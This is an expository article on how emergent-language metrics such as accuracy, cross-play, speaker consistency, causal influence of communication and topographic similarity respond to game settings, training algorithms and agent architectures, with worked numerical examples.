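# Metrics for Emergent Languages: How Settings, Algorithms and Agent Architectures Change Them, and Why Comparisons Are Hard

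## How agents invent a language and what is measured

An emergent language is a code of symbols that artificial agents develop while they learn a task together. The symbols have no meaning at first and gain it only because using them consistently helps the agents succeed. Some researchers study these codes to learn which pressures could have shaped human language, and others because they want agents that can coordinate with one another or with people. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of about ten years of this work, gives another motive, which is that the experiments may show how a neural network can come to describe continuous input, such as an image, by combining discrete symbols.

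The basic experiment derives from a signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One player knows something that the other has to act on, and can communicate it only through a signal with no prior meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes Lewis's view as being that a signal means nothing beyond the convention the pair settles on. Early computer versions used simple, largely hand-built agents. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes one from 1998 by Batali, in which a sender turned a vector representing a short phrase such as "you smile" into a string of characters, and a receiver had to recover the phrase. From about 2016, researchers moved to deep networks that learn mostly from reward.

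### One round of the game

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, used a world small enough to write out in full. Every object has three attributes with two values each: it is red or blue, a circle or a square, small or large. That makes eight objects. In the standard version of the game, which Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, take as the field's canonical example, a round in such a world runs like this:

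1. The sender, a neural network, receives one object as a list of numbers. Say it is the large red square.
2. The sender writes a message, a short string from a fixed set of symbols, such as ABB.
3. The receiver, a second network, gets the message together with several candidate objects. One is the sender's object. The others are distractors, like the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test.
4. The receiver picks a candidate. If the choice is right, both agents earn a reward, and the training procedure adjusts both networks to make the choices behind it more likely.

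In the first rounds, ABB means nothing and the receiver does no better than chance, which is 25% with four candidates. When a guess happens to be right, the reward makes the sender more likely to write that string for that object, and the receiver more likely to choose that object when it reads the string. Over many rounds, these tendencies develop into a stable code.

A neural network learns by tracing its error back through smooth calculations. Choosing one symbol from a set is an all-or-nothing step, so the error can't be traced from the receiver back to the sender, which makes training harder. Researchers therefore estimate the sender's learning signal, usually either from the reward alone or by replacing the symbols with a smooth approximation during training.

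Talebirad and colleagues instead used large language models with fixed weights as agents. These agents adapt by reading a record of the last 20 rounds and, in some conditions, notes or a table of conventions. Their sender also sees all four candidates, while the standard sender sees only its own object.

### Two forms of the game, two kinds of input

The game above is a referential game, in which the receiver picks the sender's object from a set. In a reconstruction game, the receiver must instead rebuild the object from the message alone, and the score depends on how closely the rebuilt object matches the original.

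*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) points out that a referential game becomes a reconstruction game once the candidates include every possible object. In the small world of eight objects, if the sender's object is the large red square and the only distractor is a blue circle, a message that conveys "red" is enough. If all eight objects are candidates, the message has to convey color, shape and size. So a referential game with few candidates can reward a rather vague language. In one condition of the experiment by Talebirad and colleagues, the agents had only the record of recent rounds. The pairs succeeded in 66% of the late rounds, although on average three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver used the candidates to resolve the ambiguity.

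Referential games also vary. In *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note that the sender may or may not see the distractors, and that the receiver may get the sender's exact object or only a similar one. The number of distractors ranges from zero to thousands; with none, the receiver judges whether the single object it gets is the one the sender described. Of the 34 studies whose set-ups Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 19 used a plain referential game and nine a reconstruction game. The other six used both games, let the agents exchange several messages, or placed them in an interactive environment.

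Studies also differ in how they present objects to the agents. Symbolic input is a list of numbers in which each entry has its own meaning, such as "red" or "square". With images, the attributes are implicit in the pixels and the agents must find them. In the same table, 18 studies used only symbolic input, 11 used only images or similar raw input, and five used both.

This choice affects measurement because most compositionality scores require the researcher to know what the agents are communicating about. When the agents see images, the researcher partly has to guess. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2018 experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on pairs of photographs from about 500 categories, then tested them on patches of random noise. The agents did nearly as well on the noise, so their symbols did not mean "dog" or "car". The symbols probably conveyed some comparison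 of shallow visual properties between the two pictures.

The last part of the set-up is the channel. If the vocabulary has V symbols and each message has length L, the sender can write V^L different messages. Two symbols and length three give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 messages, exactly enough for the eight objects. With fewer than eight messages, some objects must share one. Five symbols and length three give 125. If the vocabulary has eight or more symbols, the sender can give every object a one-symbol name and never needs to combine symbols. Bailey and colleagues conclude from the literature that compositional languages emerge only when the vocabulary is smaller than the number of meanings the agents have to convey.

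### Compositionality

A language is compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. Boldt and Mortensen give the example of "red car", which means a car that is red. The opposite is a holistic language, in which the whole message works as a single name and its parts have no meaning of their own. Here are two codes for the small world, both with two symbols and messages of length three.

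| Object | Attribute code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| small red circle | AAA | AAA |
| large red circle | AAB | ABB |
| small red square | ABA | BBB |
| large red square | ABB | BAA |
| small blue circle | BAA | BAB |
| large blue circle | BAB | BBA |
| small blue square | BBA | ABA |
| large blue square | BBB | AAB |

In the attribute code, the first symbol gives the color, the second the shape and the third the size. Anyone who knows this can read a message about a new object. In the scrambled code, no single symbol reveals anything about color, shape or size, and changing one attribute alters two or three symbols. But its eight messages are still all different, so two agents who have learned either code will win every round, and task success can't be used to distinguish the codes.

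The scrambled code also shows why compositionality is hard to define. The code looks arbitrary, but its first symbol is A for red circles and blue squares and B for everything else, and similar rules determine the other two symbols. Boldt and Mortensen object that the usual definition of compositionality does not limit which functions may combine the parts, or settle whether "meaning" lies in the sender's use of a message, the receiver's reading of it, or both. Bailey and colleagues report that Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi proposed a broad definition in 2020, which includes languages whose symbols make sense only within a complete message. The scrambled code arguably meets that definition. Most of the scores in common use assume a narrower one, close to one symbol for one attribute value.

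### What a metric is

A metric is a well-defined procedure that turns some property of an emergent language into a number. The procedure is obvious for a few properties, such as vocabulary size or the share of successful rounds. Researchers have to choose a procedure for measuring compositionality, and each choice implies a definition of compositionality.

Metrics also differ in whether a higher value is supposed to mean a better language. A descriptive metric only measures how much of some property a language has, and more is not necessarily better. One example is the number of distinct symbols that a sender uses. According to Peters and colleagues, a high count can reflect a rich vocabulary or a redundant one full of synonyms. An evaluation metric is supposed to measure how good a language is, so researchers want to maximize it. Boldt and Mortensen found in 2024 that the field had hardly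 any evaluation metrics. Their one clear example is a 2022 proposal by Yao and colleagues to rate an emergent language by how well a machine can translate it into a human one.

People often treat descriptive metrics as evaluation metrics, and higher compositionality as progress. Peters and colleagues doubt that this is right in general. They expect the ideal value of most metrics to be a balance point that depends on the system and its purpose. Topographic similarity (topsim), the rank correlation between distances among objects and distances among their messages, began as a descriptive metric, but in 2023 Vithanage and colleagues built an approximation of it into the training objective, so their agents were rewarded for it directly. A high topsim in such an experiment is no longer evidence that the game by itself favors compositional codes.

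The scores that matter most for comparisons fall into three families:

- **Success**: how often the receiver picks or rebuilds the right object, on familiar objects or on new combinations of attribute values.
- **Use of messages**: whether messages carry information about what the sender observed, and whether they change what the receiver does. In a plain referential game success already depends on this. In richer tasks agents can earn reward while ignoring each other.
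- **Compositionality**: topsim and its relatives, which compare the structure of messages with the structure of objects.

A language can do well on one family of metrics and badly on another. When Talebirad and colleagues gave both agents a public table of the conventions that had worked so far, the pairs succeeded in 83% of the late rounds, the best result among the five kinds of memory they compared, but topsim averaged almost zero. These figures come from three runs, and topsim varied widely between them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because agents with a lookup table have no pressure to develop messages with meaningful parts.

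### Real effects and scoring artifacts

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. If one team reports a topsim of 0.3 and another 0.5, the second team's agents did not necessarily invent the more compositional language, because the two teams usually used different games, channels, training methods and networks, and may have computed the score differently. Boldt and Mortensen warn that even within a single experiment it is hard to distinguish the effects of the environment from those of implementation details.

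Peters and colleagues call for systematic study of how existing metrics respond to changes in settings, algorithms and agent architectures. They consider such testing, done more rigorously, necessary before the metrics can support meaningful quantitative comparisons. *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* (Peters, 2025), a doctoral research plan, takes up part of this task. It proposes to build a library of metrics and to vary reward structures, agent abilities and the complexity of the environment one at a time to see which features of the language change.

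Any study of how these metrics change has to separate real effects from scoring artifacts, which look identical in a table of results. A real effect is a change in score caused by a change in the language. A scoring artifact comes from the formula, the baseline or the test conditions, while the structure of the language stays the same.

In a 2017 experiment, Kottur and colleagues had agents communicate about attributes such as color and shape. The agents developed a code with a distinct symbol for each attribute value only when the researchers sharply limited the number of symbols and removed one agent's memory, as Lazaridou and Baroni report. A rise in a compositionality score in such a case reflects a real change in the messages.

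Accuracy can change as an artifact of the test, even when the language stays the same. Suppose two agents in the small world use a code that conveys only color, and both are frozen so that neither can learn any more. The receiver discards candidates of the wrong color and guesses among the rest. If the test has one distractor, drawn at random from the other seven objects, there is a 4/7 chance that it has the other color, in which case the receiver always chooses correctly. Otherwise, the receiver has an even chance. Accuracy is therefore 4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2, or about 79%. The same agents, sending the same messages, score 49% with three distractors and 25% with all seven.

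The number of distractors used in training can also change the language itself. Agents that train against all seven get more reward if they name shape and size too, because a color-only code would earn a reward in only a quarter of the rounds. If a paper varies the number of candidates in training and testing together, its results may reflect a change in the language, a change in the difficulty of the test, or both. Testing every pair of agents on the same candidate sets would rule out a change in difficulty.

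Synonyms can lower topsim without making a language less compositional. Suppose a sender follows the attribute code but randomly uses either A or C for red. The first symbol still gives the color, and a receiver that has learned both symbols loses no information. Topsim still tends to fall, because two messages about the same red object now sometimes differ. Bailey and colleagues list synonyms and free word order among the features that the usual form of topsim penalizes, though both are common in human languages, which are compositional.

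## Task success and tests of whether messages are used

Researchers usually report task success as accuracy, the share of successful rounds. Training accuracy covers familiar objects and a familiar partner. High training accuracy shows that a pair of agents has a working code, but the pair may have memorized a name for every object.

Generalization accuracy is task success on combinations of attribute values that the agents did not see in training. In the world of eight objects, a researcher could leave the large red square out of training but still show the agents other large objects, red objects and squares. A sender that has learned the attribute code can write ABB for the missing object, and the receiver can work out what ABB means. A pair that has memorized seven unrelated names can also reach 100% in training, but it has no message for the eighth object. Researchers disagree about whether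 agents with more compositional codes generalize better.

Papers also use "generalization" for other tests. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022) used 10,000 objects, with four attributes of ten values each, and kept 10% of them as targets for the final test. The receiver had already met those objects as distractors during training, so they were new only to the sender. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) trained agents on images of one handwritten digit and tested them on images of two. Accuracy fell from 87% to 26% for agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from the reward alone. This test is harder than one with new combinations of familiar values, because the messages have to convey more than they did in training.

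### Why accuracies from different games are not comparable

Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, the share of rounds a receiver would win by guessing. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), the receiver chose among five candidates, so chance was 20%. Samiei and colleagues tested with 100 candidates, so chance was 1%. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be no better than guessing in the first game but 20 times the chance level in the second. In *LazImpa* (2020), the receiver saw no candidates and had to name one of 1,000 inputs, which puts chance at 0.1% if all inputs count equally.

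Correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Suppose a language only sorts objects into ten equally likely classes. As with the color-only code, the receiver has to guess among the candidates that fit the message. A single distractor belongs to another class 90% of the time, so accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

For larger sets, accuracy can be calculated from the number of classes present. If each candidate in a set were the target once, the receiver would be right, on average, once per class in the set. With 100 candidates, a given class is missing with probability 0.9^100, so the expected number of classes is 10 × (1 − 0.9^100). Dividing by 100 gives an accuracy of (1 − 0.9^100)/10, or about 10%.

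The usual correction for chance is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). It turns the 95% into 90% and the 10% into 9%, so the same language still gets two very different scores.

Carmeli and colleagues measured this effect in trained agents. They always trained on their Object game, which has 10,000 objects, with all objects other than the target as distractors. They varied only the number of candidates in the test. The table compares two of their channels with the ten-class language. One channel allowed a single symbol from a set of 100, and the other allowed six symbols from a set of ten.

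| Candidates in the test | Chance | Ten-class language (calculated) | One-symbol messages | Six-symbol messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 92.6% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 62.8% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 17.9% | 83.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3.6% | 44.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 15.2% |

The agents and their messages are the same within each column, so the scores fall only because the scoring changes. The last figure for the one-symbol channel is close to the maximum of 1%, because 100 messages let the receiver identify at most 100 of the 10,000 objects when all are candidates.

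An easy test also hides differences between languages. The three runs of the six-symbol channel had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points with two candidates and 22 points with 500, because some seeds had produced much more precise languages than others.

The similarity of the distractors matters as much as their number. Samiei and colleagues tested agents on photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, with 100 candidates each time, so chance was 1%. In one test the candidates were a random mix, and in the other they all came from the same class, such as one breed of dog. Agents trained with REINFORCE scored 85.8% on the random mix and 30.9% on the single class. Agents trained with Gumbel-softmax, a common smooth approximation of the symbols, scored 73.5% and 35.4%. The two tests therefore rank the algorithms differently, with REINFORCE about 12 points ahead on the random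 mix and 4.5 points behind on the single class.

Sometimes the nominal chance level is wrong because the candidates give away the answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore measures a floor, which is how well the receiver does when the real evidence is replaced with evidence from other rounds. It then reports how much of the distance between that floor and a perfect score is closed by the real evidence. The messages were English descriptions of a language model's internal state rather than an emergent code, but the results show that success in one game guarantees little about success in another. For one of the two models, receivers closed 58 to 74% of the distance when they had to pick the conversation that a description came from. When the wrong candidates were slightly altered versions of a true statement, a language model that read the same descriptions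 closed only 12%.

One way around the problem is to try each language in several games. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) calls one language more expressive than another if it generalizes at least as well in every game and better in at least one. By this standard, a language from a reconstruction game was more expressive than one from a referential game. The standard gives only a partial ranking, since two languages cannot be ranked if each generalizes better than the other in a different game.

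### Success with an unfamiliar partner

Two pairs can each have a perfect code and still fail to understand each other. Suppose one pair uses the attribute code from the world of eight objects, and a second pair uses the same code with A and B swapped. The first sender writes AAA for the small red circle, and the second receiver reads it as the large blue square. With all eight objects as candidates, this sender and receiver never succeed together, which is worse than guessing. Yet the two codes have the same structure, and any measure based on distances between messages gives them the same score.

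Cross-play tests whether agents can succeed with partners they did not train with. In the procedure from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a researcher trains several pairs separately, has each agent play with partners from every other pair, and records the scores in a grid. The diagonal holds the scores of agents with their own partners, and the average of all other cells is the cross-play score. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) states the test's condition, that the separate teams may agree beforehand on a learning method but not on seeds. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) applied cross-play to emergent languages by pairing senders with receivers that had never influenced the senders' training.

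*Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) shows that groups with the same internal accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy with strangers. The messages were sketches made of straight strokes, and the receiver chose among ten images. Kim trained 16 separate groups on handwritten digits and stopped each one when it reached 95% accuracy among its own members. When each "group" was a single agent that had learned by playing with itself, accuracy with strangers was 23%, against a chance level of 10%. For groups of 256 agents, it was 90%. Unlike arbitrary symbols, sketches can resemble their objects, so symbol-based languages may benefit less from larger groups.

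Cross-play scores also depend on how the unfamiliar partners were trained. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested two kinds of pairs in two games where the agents move around: agents trained with the same method but different seeds, and agents trained with different methods. The pairs trained with different methods performed especially poorly. A low cross-play score therefore means that separate training runs did not arrive at the same convention, though each language may still describe objects well.

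### Signaling without listening

In a plain referential game, accuracy above the floor shows that the receiver uses the messages. It does not show what the messages are about, since some agents succeeded on pure noise. Success is harder to interpret in tasks where agents also move or act, because agents trained with one method may earn more reward than those trained with another by communicating better or just by acting better.

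*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than an empty message would. The experiment tested the seemingly natural assumption that agents would not signal unless another agent listened.

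Two agents played matrix games, in which each agent chooses an action and a table gives both agents' rewards for every pair of actions. The agents had two, four or eight actions each, and four, six or ten symbols for messages. In every round, both agents saw the full table, one sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at once. Sending a message carried no penalty, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. Each agent was a small neural network trained with REINFORCE, in which the same inner layers fed separate outputs for the action and the message.

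When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new random payoffs for every round, which made the other agent's action harder to anticipate. Now each agent's message began to predict its own next action. The measure of this link is speaker consistency (SC), the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own action a:

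SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the pair occurs. If messages and actions are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and SC is 0. If an agent has two equally common actions and a separate message for each, SC is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two actions.

In the smallest games, SC was about 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random messages. A plot of one pair's behavior also showed an agent clearly announcing its next move. Both results suggested that the agents were communicating. Lowe and colleagues then changed the training in three ways and measured SC again.

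| Training condition | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Agents receive random symbols instead of the real messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output stays untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Highest possible value (calculated) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |

In the second condition, no message reached the other agent, but SC stayed the same. Rewards hardly changed either. In the smallest games, they ranged from 1.39 to 1.43 across all four conditions, a difference within the margin of error.

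The shared inner layers caused the link between an agent's messages and its actions. To choose an action, the network has to separate situations that call for different actions. The message output is computed from the same layers, so it reflects this separation even when its own weights are random. With separate networks, most of the link disappeared. Lowe and colleagues also trained other networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message did not make the predictions noticeably worse because the payoffs already contained the same information, so the other agent had little reason to use the message.

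The pattern also appeared when the agents could remember the previous five rounds and used a different learning algorithm. Lowe and colleagues expect that it can occur wherever actions and messages share layers, as they often do in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that it is common.

Even as a measure of signaling alone, SC misses messages about past observations and requests for the other agent to act, if these are unrelated to the sender's next action. Papers also use different formulas under similar names. Suppose an agent has two equally common actions and uses two interchangeable messages for each. The formula above gives an SC of 0.69, the same as without synonyms. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides the mutual information by the average entropy of actions and messages, which gives 1 without synonyms and 0.67 with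 them. The version in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where the measure originated, also falls with synonyms, because it is meant to capture a one-to-one match between messages and actions.

### Measuring influence on the receiver

Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the same formula as SC, but a is now the other agent's action. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) lists four studies that reported IC. A high value does indicate listening, but IC measures the link between messages and actions over all rounds pooled together, so it misses any response that depends on the situation.

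In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other chooses its best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in half of the rounds and action 2 in the other half. Over many rounds the announcement and the reply look unrelated, so IC is 0, even though the second agent uses the announcement to choose its reply.

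Switching off the channel after training is not a reliable test either. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so performance can drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second set of agents without a channel from the start. If the agents with a channel earn more reward, they are using it. They may still be communicating even if they don't earn more, since agents without a channel can sometimes coordinate equally well through fixed habits.

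Causal influence of communication (CIC) tests the receiver directly. The researcher freezes a situation, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. For situation t, the influence is

CIC_t = Σ p_t(a, m) × log [ p_t(a, m) / (p_t(a) × p_t(m)) ]

where p_t(a, m) is the probability that the sender would send m in this situation, multiplied by the probability that the receiver would respond to m with action a. The final score is the average over many situations. Because the comparison takes place within each situation, opposite responses in different situations no longer cancel out.

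In the matrix games with random payoffs, changing the message almost never changed what the other agent did. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of test games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight.

Lowe and colleagues report minimums of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, but by the formula the minimum should be 0. The three numbers are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so the published scores apparently include a constant. Subtracting it leaves averages of about 0.02, 0.005 and 0. A reader who compared the published 1.408 with a value of 0.3 from another implementation would wrongly conclude that Lowe and colleagues' agents listened more.

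Another weakness of CIC is that it depends on the sender's own message probabilities. Suppose each of two messages always leads the receiver to take a different action. If the sender chooses between them at random, CIC is 0.69. If the sender always sends the same message in a given situation, CIC is 0, although the receiver is just as responsive. In the example of the truthful agent, CIC is also 0, like IC, if the payoffs fully determine the agent's action and thus its message. A training method that keeps senders more random can therefore raise CIC without changing the receiver. Giving every possible message the same weight would remove this artifact.

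CIC in this form also measures only a message's effect on the receiver's next action, so it misses effects on later actions. Its value can fall even when communication has not failed. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), a trained guide sent messages to a new learner in a navigation task, and CIC tended to decline as the learner gained experience and relied less on guidance.

Peters's more basic objection is that CIC highlights order-following and overlooks a receiver's ability to assess a message and then reject or reinterpret it. If a receiver can sometimes check messages against its own observations and ignores those it finds to be false, the ignored messages have no influence, which lowers CIC. A receiver that follows every message blindly gets a higher score, although it is the worse listener. CIC can still show that the careful receiver listens, because that receiver responds to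 messages it can't check. But a higher CIC is not evidence of better communication. Peters's 2025 research plan includes a new measure of listening that would take such judgment into account.

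## Topographic similarity and the choices inside it

Neither task success nor influence on the receiver shows how a language is built, so neither can distinguish the attribute code from the scrambled code. Researchers most often use topsim to measure structure, and 26 of the 35 studies whose methods Bailey and colleagues tabulate report it. Topsim is based on the idea that similar meanings get similar messages in a compositional language. For example, "large red circle" and "large red square" share two of their three words because the objects share two of their three attributes.

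The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. Brighton and Kirby (2006), in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, represented every meaning as a point in one square and every signal as a point in another. Each simulated learner in a chain learned the language from a sample of its predecessor's output. The first language was random, but after many generations, neighboring meanings had neighboring signals, an arrangement they called a topographic mapping. They showed this with pictures of distorted grids. Later papers credit them with a correlation score, but the 2006 paper contains no formula for one.

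*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) applied topographic similarity (topsim) to deep-learning agents in the form that became standard. The agents described everyday concepts such as "cat" and "sofa", each represented by a list of 573 yes-or-no properties. Topsim was 0.13 when messages were limited to two symbols, 0.16 when the limit was five and 0.26 when it was ten.

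### The procedure on four objects

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of objects and record the sender's message for each.
2. For every pair of objects, calculate the distance between the two objects.
3. For the same pairs, calculate the distance between the two messages.
4. Rank the pairs by each distance and correlate the two rankings.

Written as a formula, this is

topsim = ρ( d_O(x_i, x_j), d_M(m_i, m_j) ), over all pairs i < j

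where x_i is an object, m_i its message, d_O and d_M are the two distance measures, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The result lies between −1 and 1. A set of n objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four objects and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

As an example, four objects vary in color and shape, and each is written as two digits. The first digit gives the color (0 for red, 1 for blue) and the second gives the shape (0 for circle, 1 for square). Each of the three languages below gives every object its own message.

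| Object | Language P | Language X | Language F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00, red circle | 00 | 00 | pr |
| 01, red square | 01 | 01 | sp |
| 10, blue circle | 10 | 11 | qr |
| 11, blue square | 11 | 10 | sq |

P spells out the attributes. X is P with the last two messages swapped. F has one symbol for each value (p for red, q for blue, r for circle, s for square), but the shape symbol comes second for circles and first for squares.

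The distance between two objects is the number of attributes in which they differ. The distance between two messages is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. The last column instead uses a distance that ignores order and counts only the symbols in one message that have no match in the other.

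| Pair | Objects | P | X | F | F, order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Topsim** | | **1** | **−0.5** | **0.5** | **1** |

For P, the two lists of distances are identical, so the correlation is 1. For X, pairs with equal distances share the average of their ranks, so the four pairs of objects at distance 1 each get rank 2.5 and the two at distance 2 each get rank 5.5. Subtracting the average rank, 3.5, leaves −1, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1 for the objects and −1, 2, −1, −1, 2, −1 for the messages. The products of the corresponding numbers add up to −6 and the squares in each list add up to 12, so the correlation is −6/12 = −0.5.

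Ties like these are typical because distances take only a few values. The textbook shortcut for Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), is correct only when there are no ties. Here d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The shortcut would give −0.03 for X.

In a world this small, the score can also take only two values. Of the 24 ways to assign P's four messages to the four objects, eight score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so a random assignment has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

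For the eight-object world, the same calculation gives 0.98 for the attribute code and −0.79 for the scrambled code. Random assignments average zero, so a strongly negative score is also a sign of structure. The scrambled code systematically contradicts topsim's assumption that similar objects have similar messages, because changing one attribute alters two or three symbols but changing all three alters only one.

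### What published studies chose

Bailey and colleagues recorded how the 26 studies calculated topsim:

| Choice | Used in the 26 studies |
|---|---|
| Distance between messages | Levenshtein 24 (implied but not stated in 12), Hamming 1, not stated 1 |
| Distance between meanings | cosine 12 (implied in 4), Hamming 10, Euclidean 1, Levenshtein 1, more than one 2 |
| What stands for the meaning | lists of attributes 23 (assumed by the survey in 2), output of an image-recognition network 2, both 1 |

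Recent work mostly makes the same choices. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation and the Levenshtein distance, explicitly following earlier papers. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses the Hamming distance for messages instead.

Bailey and colleagues knew of no systematic test of how topsim behaves with other distances, and none seems to have appeared since. But we can still work out the effects of many choices using small examples. Some choices are harmless, while others reverse the ranking of languages.

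### The distance between messages

The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two messages of equal length differ. It often agrees with the Levenshtein distance, but not when one message is a shifted version of the other. In the attribute code, the small red square is ABA and the large blue circle is BAB. The messages differ at all three positions, so their Hamming distance is 3. Deleting the first A and adding a B at the end turns ABA into BAB, so their Levenshtein distance is only 2. This pair alone is why the attribute code scores 0.98 instead of 1. Longer messages with few symbols allow more such shifts.

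Ignoring order changes the scores much more. It raises F's score from 0.5 to 1, which seems right because every symbol in F has one fixed meaning. But it lowers P's score from 1 to 0. P uses the same two symbols for color and shape, so 01 and 10 count as identical messages even though the objects they describe share no attribute. A study that used only the Levenshtein distance would therefore rank P above F, and ignoring order would reverse that ranking. Each distance builds in an assumption about whether position carries meaning.

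Topsim also depends on the unit in which message distance is counted. All the distances so far treat a single symbol as the smallest unit of meaning, but a language with few symbols needs several for each "word". In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, objects were strings of four letters, each with eight possible values, and messages were strings of twelve binary symbols. A perfectly regular code gives each letter its own block of three symbols, but its topsim is only 0.497 because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols. If the distance counted changed blocks instead, it would equal the number of changed letters, and the same code would score 1.

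In a second game in the same study, the messages were too short for separate blocks. The regular solution is to read the whole object as a number in base six and write that number in binary. Changing one letter can then change symbols all over the message, and even a perfect version of this code scores only 0.183. The study therefore reports each topsim as a fraction of the perfect code's score on the same objects, and never compares raw values between the games. The language that emerged in the first game scored 0.472, which looks mediocre but is 95% of the perfect code's score. This correction works only if the researcher knows which perfect code to use as the reference. A language built on a different regular principle could get a low fraction despite being regular.

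Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, found similar ceilings when they built artificial languages in which every attribute value had its own string of several characters. Three compositional designs averaged between 0.62 and 0.63, whether the characters for each value were kept together or interleaved with others. When the strings varied in length, the average fell to 0.45. A random language scored 0. A topsim of 0.6 can therefore be near the maximum for a fully compositional language in one setting and a clear sign of irregularity in another.

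One remedy is to divide the messages into word-like units before comparing them. Bailey and colleagues report that Ueda and co-workers calculate topsim twice, once over symbols and once over these units. The second score also depends on how well the procedure finds word boundaries.

### The distance between meanings

The most common disagreement in the table, between cosine and Hamming distance, often has no effect on topsim. Many studies represent each object as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each possible value of each attribute and a 1 for each value the object has. If two objects have the same value for k of n attributes, their cosine similarity is k/n, their Hamming distance (the number of attributes in which they differ) is n − k, and the Euclidean distance between their lists is √(2(n − k)). All three measures put pairs of objects in the same order, from most to least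 alike. Spearman's correlation uses only the order, so topsim is the same for all three, except that cosine similarity reverses its sign. This is why Lazaridou and colleagues take the negative of the correlation.

This equivalence does not hold when objects have different numbers of properties, as in the concepts that Lazaridou and colleagues used. For example, two objects that have two properties each and share one of them differ in two entries of the list, so their Hamming distance is 2. Two objects that have eleven properties each and share ten also have a Hamming distance of 2, but their cosine similarity is 0.91, compared with 0.5 for the first pair.

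It also fails when the values are quantities. Every change of size counts the same if small, medium and large are treated as unrelated values, but small is closer to medium than to large if they are coded as the numbers 1, 2 and 3. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), in which agents forage for items, uses the items' positions and scores as the meanings. Topsim then depends partly on whether neighboring positions get similar messages, which is a different property from having one symbol per value.

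A more fundamental choice is which attributes to treat as separate. X scores −0.5 when the attributes are color and shape. Its second symbol is 0 for red circles and blue squares and 1 for the other two objects. If the researcher described the objects by their color and by whether they are in the group "red circle or blue square", each symbol would stand for one attribute, so X would score 1 and P would drop to −0.5. The agents may not divide up the objects by color and shape, even though that description seems natural to people.

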